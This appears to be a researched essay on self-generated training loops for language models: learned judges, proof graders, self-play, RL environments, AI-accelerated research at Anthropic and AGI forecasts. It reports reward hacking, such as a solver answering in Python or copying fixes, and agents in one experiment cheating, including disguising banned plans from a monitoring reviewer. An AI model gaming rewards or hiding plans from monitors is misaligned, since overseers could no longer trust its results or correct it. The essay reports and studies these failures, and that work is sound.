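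In 2024, researchers at Meta and New York University introduced self-rewarding language models, in which one model both answers requests and judges the answers. The model writes several answers to a request, scores them, and trains to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. Because this training also changes the judge, the model might improve at both answering and judging. But it can also reinforce the judge's biases, as *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) points out. An outside judge avoids some of this circularity, but *JURY-RL* (2026) notes that the judge's biases can then pass into the model it trains.

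*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) measured some of these biases with 150 examples chosen to mislead a judge through length, formatting or a confident tone. Without a rubric, the nine models tested preferred the right answer between 36 and 54 per cent of the time on average, so none did much better than chance. Giving the judge a rubric raised the averages to between 64 and 84 per cent. Because the examples were deliberately difficult, these figures overstate how often judges fail in ordinary use. But training reinforces whatever earns a high score, so a model will tend to find such weaknesses.

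*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes one such case. The developers trained a judge on about 98,000 pairs of answers in four Indian languages, with another model choosing the better answer in each pair. Training against this judge raised the model's scores from the judge. But on tasks that called for English output, the share of answers in the right script fell from 98.6 to 24.5 per cent, because the model often copied the original text instead. The judge was not shown the model's hidden reasoning. When the developers also rewarded short reasoning, its average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's scores kept rising. The problem remained when 30 per cent of the training tasks had a checker.

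### Training a grader for proofs

The most successful trained grader works in mathematics, on proofs written in ordinary language. No program can check these proofs reliably, but they are still right or wrong. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) began with 17,503 competition problems. A model wrote proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them 1 if complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors and 0 if fatally flawed. The grader then trained on these scores. If it gave a proof the score *s*′ and the expert gave *s*, its reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|.

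A grader can earn this reward by correctly giving a bad proof 0 while describing an error that isn't there. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the grader's explanations and trained a second grader to check whether the faults it reported were real. They multiplied the original reward by the second grader's score, so the first grader needed both a correct score and an accurate explanation to earn a high reward. The second grader's average rating of these explanations rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

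The model that writes proofs had a different weakness. When it assessed its own work, it tended to call a proof correct even if the separate grader easily found mistakes in it. Shao and colleagues changed its reward to

*R* = 0.76*R*_proof + 0.24*R*_assessment,

where the second part is high only if the model's assessment of its own proof is accurate and well explained. A good proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. A hopeless proof earns 0.24 if the model fully admits its faults and nothing if the model calls it perfect. It therefore pays the model to look for mistakes and fix them before finishing.

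The grader also has to improve as the proofs do. Shao and colleagues do this by spending more computation on grading. The grader reads each new proof many times, and the second grader checks every fault it reports. A proof gets the low score if enough readings report a confirmed fault, and 1 if none do. Training on these labels teaches the next grader to find in one reading what previously took many. In the last two rounds, this procedure completely replaced human scoring, and spot checks found that its labels agreed well with experts' labels.

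Reading a proof repeatedly can catch errors that a single reading would probably miss. If each reading has a 10 per cent chance of detecting an error, and the readings are independent, 64 readings have a 99.9 per cent chance of detecting it at least once. But readings by the same model are not fully independent. If the grader can't identify why a step is wrong, it may miss the error all 64 times, and the proof will enter the training data with a perfect score.

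The resulting model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. For these results, it ran a long search, revising a pool of proofs until one passed all 64 readings. Human experts marked the final proofs, so the scores do not depend on the grader's opinion. This is strong evidence that a grader can stay ahead of the model it trains for two rounds after people stop labelling. However, people had already taught the grader what a good proof looks like, and mathematicians agree about this far more than lawyers agree about good advice.

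Grading gets harder in more advanced mathematics. In *AdvancedMathBench*, a 2026 test of general-purpose models, the best model rejected flawed proofs for a valid reason only 55.8 per cent of the time. Two of the models tested recognised over 95 per cent of the valid proofs but caught less than a third of the flawed ones. A training loop that used such a grader would reward many bad proofs. Specialised training and repeated reading should help, but the improvement would have to be large.

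Kimi K2, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, combined the two routes. It used written rubrics to judge which of its own answers to open-ended requests were better, and its developers kept updating it as a judge on tasks with verifiable answers, which stops its judgments from drifting on those tasks. For other tasks, the method assumes that a model that gets better at judging code and mathematics also gets better at judging work such as essays.

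### Self-play with a learned judge

Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, tried the full proposer-and-solver arrangement on ordinary requests. A single model with 3 billion parameters wrote the requests as proposer and answered them as solver. An outside reward model, trained to reflect people's preferences, scored the answers. Training rewarded the solver for raising this score and the proposer for finding requests that lowered it.

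*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* measured the effect of self-play by having GPT-4o compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. Against itself, the original model would win about a third of these comparisons, with the rest split between ties and losses. Self-play with no training data raised the win rate to 40.6 per cent, almost the same as the 40.9 per cent from RL on a standard collection of requests. Adding self-play after that RL raised it to 43.1 per cent. On one set of conversational requests the win rate rose from 28.7 to 46.3 per cent, but on another set, made up of typical chatbot questions, self-play made the model worse. A later version of the paper also reports improvements in mathematics and coding.

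The first version of the loop sometimes degenerated. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, whatever the question. Kuba and colleagues found that higher scores from this reward model did not lead to better results in the comparisons. They switched to a more reliable reward model and had a fixed copy of the original model rate each exchange for clarity and usefulness. They report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely, but they do not show steady improvement over a long run.

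One of their examples shows why a judge of this kind is a weak check on correctness. After 1,000 updates, the proposer generated a request for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres with the air from one scuba tank. The solver's well-organised reply gave the pressure at that depth as about 1,000 times the surface pressure, when it is about 11 times. Neither a preference score nor a rating for clarity is sure to catch such a mistake. Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that without verifiable answers, the quality of the judge limits how good the model can become.

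Chu and colleagues try to raise that limit by training the judge inside the loop, using pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it. In some pairs, the solver's answer should beat the proposer's, because only the solver has trained to answer questions well. In others, the system splits a task into parts, solves each part and combines the results, and the combined answer should beat one written in a single attempt. This is Christiano's idea of amplification, used here to train a judge. If *J*(*y*) is the judge's score for an answer, *y*⁺ the answer that should be better and *y*⁻ the other, training reduces

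−log σ(*J*(*y*⁺) − *J*(*y*⁻)),

where σ turns the difference in scores into a probability that the first answer is better.

The method scored 4.2 points higher than earlier self-play methods on 11 tests with verifiable answers and 8.0 points higher on three without. It kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the earlier methods got worse after two. But the judge began as a reward model already trained on preference data. The assumptions behind the pairs can also fail. For example, a poem written in separate parts may be worse than one written in a single attempt, yet the judge would learn to prefer it. If that happened often, continued training would make the judge worse, and therefore the solver too.

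Work on physical tasks also suggests that judges need updating, often with help from people. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a robot system that refits its judge to the robot's latest attempts. After two rounds, success on two real tasks had risen from 64 to 84 per cent and from 60 to 86 per cent, 8 to 12 points better than with a fixed judge. In *VeriFine* (2026), on driving decisions, an AI agent rewrites the judge's rubric when progress stalls and asks human experts to settle disagreements. The correlation between the judge's ratings and people's rose from 0.55 to 0.85. The system in *Reward Engine* (2026) tests a grader against counterexamples before using it, checks each repair against the cases collected so far, and then freezes the grader while it is in use. Freezing the grader prevents it from drifting, but a model that keeps improving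 may become too capable for it to judge well.

### Borrowing a check from somewhere else

A loop can sometimes train on a checkable task that is close to the intended one. *Hallucination Self-Play* does this for hallucinations, defined here as claims that a source document does not support. A generator reads a document and writes a misleading answer to a question about it, and a detector learns to tell misleading answers from faithful ones. The generator's reward is highest when the detector catches its answer only occasionally, and it follows the same formula that Absolute Zero uses for its proposer.

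Without safeguards, the generator wrote true answers. The detector rarely flagged these as hallucinations, so they earned the high rewards meant for subtle hallucinations. The researchers therefore rewarded an answer only if it left out the known correct answer or mentioned a name found in neither the document nor the question. The generator then produced empty answers or refusals, so the researchers penalized those as well. When they checked answers by hand, nine out of ten contained a hallucination with both safeguards, compared with none out of ten without the first.

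Three rounds of self-play raised the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of hallucinations it catches with the share of its flags that are correct, from 70.1 after ordinary RL to 72.9, 73.8 and then 74.3. GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 74.5. The self-play used only question answering, but the biggest gain was in checking written descriptions of data, from 72.2 to 81.4. In a separate experiment, training against a fixed generator raised the detector's score from 82.5 to 83.3 in one round, but the score then fell to 73.6. Training against an improving generator raised it to 84.4. A grader can therefore get better by practising against a generator trained to fool it, although the gains shrank each round. The training still relied on human work, in the form of labelled hallucinations at the start and a collection of questions with known answers during self-play.

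*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a single hard programming problem whose solution the system cannot check. A proposer writes easier, related problems, and a solver practises on those before attempting the original. For instance, one original problem gives a list of numbers and asks for the largest number that divides every member of some group of *K* of them, where the group must include a given number. One of the practice problems drops that requirement and asks for the largest number that divides at least *K* numbers in the list. For each practice problem, the proposer writes a program, then builds the question and tests from what the program does. Running the program gives the answers, so the question and answers should match.

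Self-play raised the average share of correct answers by 35 percentage points, with no way of checking the original problems. On problems where the right answer was only the solver's third most common or lower, majority voting failed completely, but self-play still solved some. The solver had therefore learned something from the practice problems that it could not have learned from agreement among its own answers.

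The gain was close to zero on problems that the original model solved in no more than about 10 per cent of its attempts. Yoshiyama and colleagues conclude that the method makes a model more reliable at things it can partly do, and that discovering a solution far beyond its ability remains an open problem. The title's claim to work "without a verifier" applies only to the original problem, because Python checks every practice problem. A model could easily invent simpler cases to practise for a legal question, but it could not work out who should win them by running a program.

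### What would count as a general loop

A convincing test would begin with a strong, extensively trained model, since large gains on a base model may only mean that it has learned how to answer questions. One copy would practise only on checkable tasks, and a second would also practise on open-ended work that it graded itself. A third would use the same amount of computation to practise on human-made tasks. People outside the project would judge all three on work such as legal advice, teaching and business planning, without knowing which copy had produced it. Where possible, the test would use real outcomes, such as whether a student who had worked with the model passed an exam a month later.

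If the first copy improved substantially on this work, that would be evidence for broad transfer. If the second did better still, and its grades agreed more closely with expert opinion each round without new human labels, that would be evidence for self-grading. The improvement would also have to last for many rounds and match or beat what the third copy gained from human-made tasks. No experiment so far comes close to meeting all these conditions. DeepSeekMath-V2 comes closest on self-grading, but in a subject where experts can agree on the right grade. Zero-data pretraining comes closest on transfer, but with models too small to hold a conversation.

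## What AI developers do in practice

Commercial developers train far larger models than the researchers in these experiments do, and publish far less about how they do it. Their documents, some interviews and one long outside review of Anthropic still give a rough idea of who supplies each part of the loop.

### The loop, part by part

Models generate the attempts used in RL, and developers also save the successful ones and train models to copy them. Barber and Denain heard that companies trailing the leaders are more interested in copying, because RL is hard to run at large scale. Copying needs only one good attempt at each task, while RL needs several attempts of varying quality and a reliable way to grade them.

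A typical grader runs a set of tests or has a language model compare the attempt with a rubric. The developers of Kimi K2 and DeepSeekMath-V2 also trained the grader. Tests are a limited guide even in programming. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees pointed out that many solutions may pass the tests, though some make better engineering choices.

Models also write some of the training material. Anthropic describes three steps in aligning Claude (training it to behave as the company intends). Claude learns from documents that fit Anthropic's written principles, from examples of good answers to difficult questions, and from a varied set of RL environments. In the company's experiments, a language model wrote the documents. Claude learns from them by predicting the text, much as in pre-training, so this model-written data is not part of an RL loop.

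People still design most of the tasks and environments and make the main decisions about training. Anthropic staff told METR that research at the company advances mainly through AI assistance rather than fully autonomous contributions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Leading developers rarely disclose what share of their RL tasks a model wrote, or how much of the reward depends on a model's judgement. Their suppliers often don't know either. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to say how much customers use purchased environments for RL and how much they use them to collect good attempts for a model to copy. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether any leading commercial model was trained in a loop like Absolute Zero's, where the model sets its own problems.

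### What training adds to a base model

An exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 produced rare figures on how much the later stages of training contribute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies pace AI development partly by pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a base model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

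The table shows figures for four OpenAI models, taken from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's essay. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| Model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
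| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four models but scores below o1 and o3, which OpenAI trained with RL to reason at length. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

Training loops therefore seem to account for much of the recent progress, at least on the tasks in the index. Those tasks are easy to check, so they resemble what the models practised, and reasoning models also use more computation on each answer. The figures are good evidence that graded practice makes models more capable, but not that models can set the practice themselves, because people supplied most of it.

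According to IT之家, Kaplan said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that many took far fewer. Kaplan warned that limiting only pre-training loss could push developers to rely more on RL. If the practice environments had flawed rewards, models might learn to chase scores or pick up goals their developers did not intend.

### Who builds the environments

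Specialised start-ups build many of the environments that developers use. Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now sell environments too. One founder told Barber and Denain that such companies are attractive mainly because they can staff a large project quickly. AI developers have also been building more of their own environments, partly to avoid suppliers' margins and partly to keep their training priorities secret.

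A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, while a good copy of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack can cost around $300,000. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures per quarter, and exclusive use costs four or five times as much as shared use. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That is small compared with the cost of computing, which could reach about $19 billion in 2026 for OpenAI's research and development alone.

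Mechanize, a company in this business, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each task during RL. Most tasks cost less than that to make, so a bad task can waste more money on computing than it cost to make.

The interviewees' main worry was reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. For example, a model that has to fix a bug may look through later versions of the project and copy the programmers' fix. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to make a grader that withstands such tricks.

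Models can write the code for environments, but two interviewees associated this with poor work. One complained about buggy copies of websites that people had made with AI-written code. Another worried that contractors hired for their expertise would just have a language model do the job. The small models in EvoEnv did write useful environments, but these were self-contained puzzles, which are much simpler than a working copy of an office program.

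Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading developers, and he considers human expertise the bottleneck. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he cites environments that train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Designing the tasks requires people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and few are available to hire. Recording experts at work would be cheaper, but the recordings would probably be too unstructured for current training methods. McIntyre expects this could change eventually, but says developers who go too fast now will "just produce slop".

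McIntyre's company sells this kind of expertise, so it benefits if customers believe the expertise is scarce. But Barber and Denain heard much the same from researchers at AI companies, who found it hard to supervise contractors and check their work. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, however, expects the market to overcome the shortage. Transformer reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has grown to billions of dollars a year, and that some people guess that generating data takes about 20 per cent of developers' computing. If that guess is right, models already produce training data on a very large scale, even though people still design many of the tasks.

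Developers' purchases also provide indirect evidence about transfer. Maths and coding tasks came first, but one founder told Barber and Denain that maths tasks, though easy to create, don't transfer as well to other abilities. Demand has been growing for tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. If practice on puzzles were enough to make a model good at office work, developers would have less reason to pay for copies of office software. This evidence is weak, because developers may just find it quicker to train on the job they want done, but it suggests that transfer is far from automatic.

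### Claude Sonnet 5 trains a stronger model

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested how much of this work models can take over. They had AI agents look for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, flattery and giving in to prompt injection.

In the main experiment, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each problem. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip. A separate program scored the trained model, the agents shared their results, and the cycle repeated for up to 48 hours. Before each run, another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code and blocked any method that used test data or copied the answers of a stronger model.

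The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result that training closed. Chen and colleagues combined these shares with a geometric mean to discourage agents from neglecting one benchmark to do well on the others. If a method closed 90, 90 and 10 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average would be 63 per cent, but the geometric mean would be 43 per cent.

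The best methods closed between 26 per cent (for flattery) and 96 per cent (for reward hacking) of the gap. They also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on larger models. On all seven problems for which experienced safety researchers proposed ideas, the agents beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and picking the best of roughly 150 methods favours methods that scored well by luck.

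About three-quarters of the methods the agents proposed in their AI research used self-training, in which a separate small model learned from text it had generated itself.

Chen and colleagues then ran a test closer to building a successor, giving Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that had completed some but not most of its alignment training. The two models were close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic (2026) had judged in Sonnet 5's system card that the model did not reach the company's threshold for automated AI research.

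Sonnet 5 had to improve all ten behaviours together, because correcting one can make another worse. It could write training data but not change the training method. The score came from Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents difficult situations for another and a judge rates how the second model behaves. Chen and colleagues rejected any solution that made Opus 4.8 refuse more harmless requests or become more aware that it was being tested.

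In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72 per cent.

Anthropic calculates that this was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. The comparison overstates Sonnet 5's advantage, because the normal procedure has to prepare a model for far more than these ten problems. Sonnet 5 also optimised its data against the same kind of audit that measured the result, and nobody tested whether the improvement would last through further RL on other tasks. Still, a slightly weaker model produced useful training data for a stronger one in two and a half days, which the experiments with small models could not show.

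People chose the ten problems, the audit, the training method and the side effects that would disqualify a solution, while models supplied the training examples, test situations and grades. This was AI research on one part of a training process, with a goal that people had already made measurable. It differed from self-play because Sonnet 5's weights never changed and the grades served to choose between sets of examples rather than to reward individual attempts.

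Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a better score by chance. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one group. None of the cheating produced a winning method, and only one case, a resubmission that scored better by chance, reached the top three.

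A 2.4 per cent rate of attempted cheating is less reassuring in a long search, because 150 methods would include three or four attempts on average, and choosing the highest score favours any that succeed. The monitor that looked for cheating relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, and Anthropic warns that later models may not reveal their intentions in what they write.

### Has AI sped up AI development?

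Most of the public evidence on speed concerns AI doing research and engineering, rather than models training on their own feedback. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its codebase, and that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledged that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

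In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for research. Suppose that researchers spent half their time on coding before AI, and that their output *Y* depends on code, *C*, and all other work, *N*, according to a standard formula in economics:

*Y* = *C*^½ × *N*^½.

If *C* rises eightfold and *N* stays the same, output rises by the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times. If code were useless without a matching amount of other work, even instant coding could only double the amount of code, because the other half of the work would take as long as before, so an eightfold increase would not happen. Kwa concluded that the gain per researcher was plausibly more than twofold.

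Kwa's conclusion is weakest in assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. When code is easy to produce, engineers may write a lot of it for ideas they would once have dropped. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

Staff estimates are higher still. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much. By October, people using the company's best internal model put the figure at around 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the October answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and the framing of its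 questions, and noted that people find it hard to judge such effects accurately.

A speed-up also depends on the slowest part of the work. Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of the code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs. This share is easy to mistake for a speed-up. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only a third faster.

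Choosing what to work on is one of the slower parts of research to automate. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A judge, also a Claude model, preferred the suggestion from Anthropic's best model to the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. But when the researcher's choice was already good, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20 per cent of the time.

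METR's own assessment is the most careful attempt to measure the overall effect. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speed-up of around 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. On Anthropic's capability index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

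The result depends partly on how the analysis is done and which models it includes. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Adding recent unreleased internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

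METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it, but considered this guess very uncertain. On the simplest reading, the pace without AI would have risen to about 1.2 times its old level instead of doubling.

According to Infobae, METR also says that the index may exaggerate the improvement because its tasks are easy to verify, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look better by comparison. The first concern also matters for self-training, because if Anthropic improved its RL on checkable tasks during this period, the index could have risen faster than the models' ability at other work. METR measured the combined result, so its estimate does not separate the effect of better training loops from that of other research.

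Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster too.

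In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version of the same document called a speed-up of more than twofold plausible, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

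Anthropic has reasons both to overstate and to understate how fast its AI development is progressing. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and fast progress appeals to investors. Its chief executive had also called for the industry to slow down, and fast progress supports that argument. But a company that wants to avoid stricter safety requirements has a reason to understate its speed. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, apart from free use of their models, so its judgement is more credible than Anthropic's own, even though the evidence is hidden.

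The Indian Express notes that METR's report covers only Anthropic, so it does not establish whether other developers have sped up as much.

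## How forecasts use the loop

Some forecasts of very capable AI depend on self-generated training working, because they predict that developers will run out of human text. Others depend on AI doing AI research, and could come true even if self-play never spread beyond mathematics and code.

### A way past the data shortage

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. The forecast appears in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his widely read essay series *Situational Awareness*. He extrapolated growth in computing power and in the efficiency of algorithms, which together would give models about 100,000 times the effective computation behind GPT-4. He also expected developers to remove obvious handicaps, such as having to answer a hard question without time to think.

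The main threat to these trends was a shortage of text. Meta's Llama 3 had trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, while a large crawl of the web contained about 30 trillion after deduplication. Repeating the same text helps for a while, but the benefit almost disappears after about 16 passes. Aschenbrenner expected progress to plateau unless developers found something new.

AlphaGo first learned by imitating human games, then improved through self-play. Aschenbrenner thought that an equivalent of this second step would get language models past the data shortage and eventually past human ability. In this forecast, the loop keeps an existing trend going. If the loop fails, powerful AI comes later, and Aschenbrenner saw "a very real chance" of that.

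The reasons for optimism were indirect, and none of them showed that a language model could do what AlphaGo had done. People learn from a dense maths textbook by thinking it over, discussing it and trying problems, so perhaps models could too. Industry insiders were confident, and deep learning had already overcome many supposed limits.

The forecast has held up fairly well so far. RL on checkable problems has since kept capabilities rising, but people designed most of the tasks. Developers have therefore got around the shortage using only part of AlphaGo's second step.

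### The March 2027 step

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander, gives dates for a self-generated training loop at an invented company called OpenBrain. The company's AI systems make its algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026 and about three times as fast by January 2027. In March 2027, three data centres full of copies of a model called Agent-2 produce training data, while two more update the model's weights.

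Thousands of other copies work as researchers, and their discoveries include a more efficient form of amplification and distillation. The model reaches conclusions by thinking for longer, using tools or consulting other AIs, and RL then trains it to reach the same conclusions more directly. Kokotajlo and colleagues credit AlphaGo with this method. Their description fits AlphaGo Zero better, because the original AlphaGo did not search during its self-play training.

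In the AI 2027 scenario, early versions of the loop have worked for years on maths and coding problems with clear answers. In March 2027, models also become good enough at judging more subjective things, such as the quality of a piece of work, for the loop to spread to many other tasks.

The scenario gives little evidence for this step. It says that self-improvement for general intelligence had already seen minor successes, and links to *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, an early test of Christiano's idea. One reader objected that the test covered only five narrow algorithmic tasks. Another replied that the link was meant to support the remark about past successes, not the prediction about subjective tasks. That is fair, but it adds no support for the prediction. DeepSeekMath-V2, which came out later in 2025, is better evidence, though only for grading proofs.

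The scenario's date depends less on this step than the story suggests. Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast when AI would code better than any person by extrapolating METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete, then allowing for the differences between those tasks and real work. Progress in coding could follow that trend even if models remained poor judges of subjective work. It would be harder to explain how progress spread to other skills, though the scenario includes a second way. Once Agent-3, the next model, takes over the coding, OpenBrain uses it to build environments for skills it lacks, such as choosing which experiments to run.

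*AI 2027* was not meant as a firm prediction of the date. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the writers wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that a specific hypothesis can be worth working through even if it is unlikely. When they published it, 2027 was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but their median estimates were later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030.

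### How the forecast has moved

Their forecasts have since moved in both directions. In July 2025, changes to their model made the median for a superhuman coder a year and a half later. By April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define an automated coder as an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

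In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines slightly and added two kinds of evidence, revenue and how much AI speeds up software engineers. They assume that the speed-up minus one doubles at regular intervals. For example, if AI makes engineers twice as fast today, they will be three times as fast after one doubling, five times after two and nine times after three.

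The largest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define its arrival as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

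Their main reason was METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, from which they calculated that AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They checked the new forecast with several simple extrapolations, which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. When they adjusted their own model to match METR's figure, the median was February 2027. That model had just been badly wrong, so it is a weak basis for predicting a date three months away, and they acknowledge that they don't yet know why it was wrong.

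This revision rests mainly on AI research, since METR's estimate does not isolate the effect of self-generated training.

### Other current forecasts

Clark's forecast of a 60 per cent chance that an AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 also rests on AI research. Clark gave 30 per cent for 2027. Together, these figures imply that if 2027 passes without such an AI, the chance for 2028 is (0.6 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3), or about 43 per cent. If 2028 also passed without one, Clark would conclude that the current approach has some fundamental deficiency.

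Clark argues that most AI research is routine engineering, which AI is already good at, and cites benchmarks as evidence. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI can reproduce a research paper's results from its code, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5 per cent in September 2024 to 95.5 per cent in December 2025. PostTrainBench is closer to self-training, because an AI agent has to train a small model to do better on a given test. In April 2026 the best agents scored 25 to 28 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for versions trained by human experts. Clark kept the figure for 2027 low because AI had not yet shown much creativity, but AI's later results in mathematics have weakened that reservation.

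Two founders of DeepMind have forecast when AGI will arrive. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis expects it within two to three years. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reported Legg's provisional estimate. Both forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, so AGI would count whether it came from self-training, automated research or something else.

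| Forecast | Prediction | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | AI could plausibly do an AI researcher's work by 2027 | Trends in computing and algorithms, with self-training to get past the data shortage |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | A superhuman coder in March 2027, in the scenario | Trends in task length and AI research, with self-training to spread the gains |
| Clark, May 2026 | 60% chance that AI can build its own successor by the end of 2028 | AI research |
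| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI within two to three years | Either or neither |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher, probably in 2027 | AI research |
| Legg, November 2026 | 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 | Either or neither |

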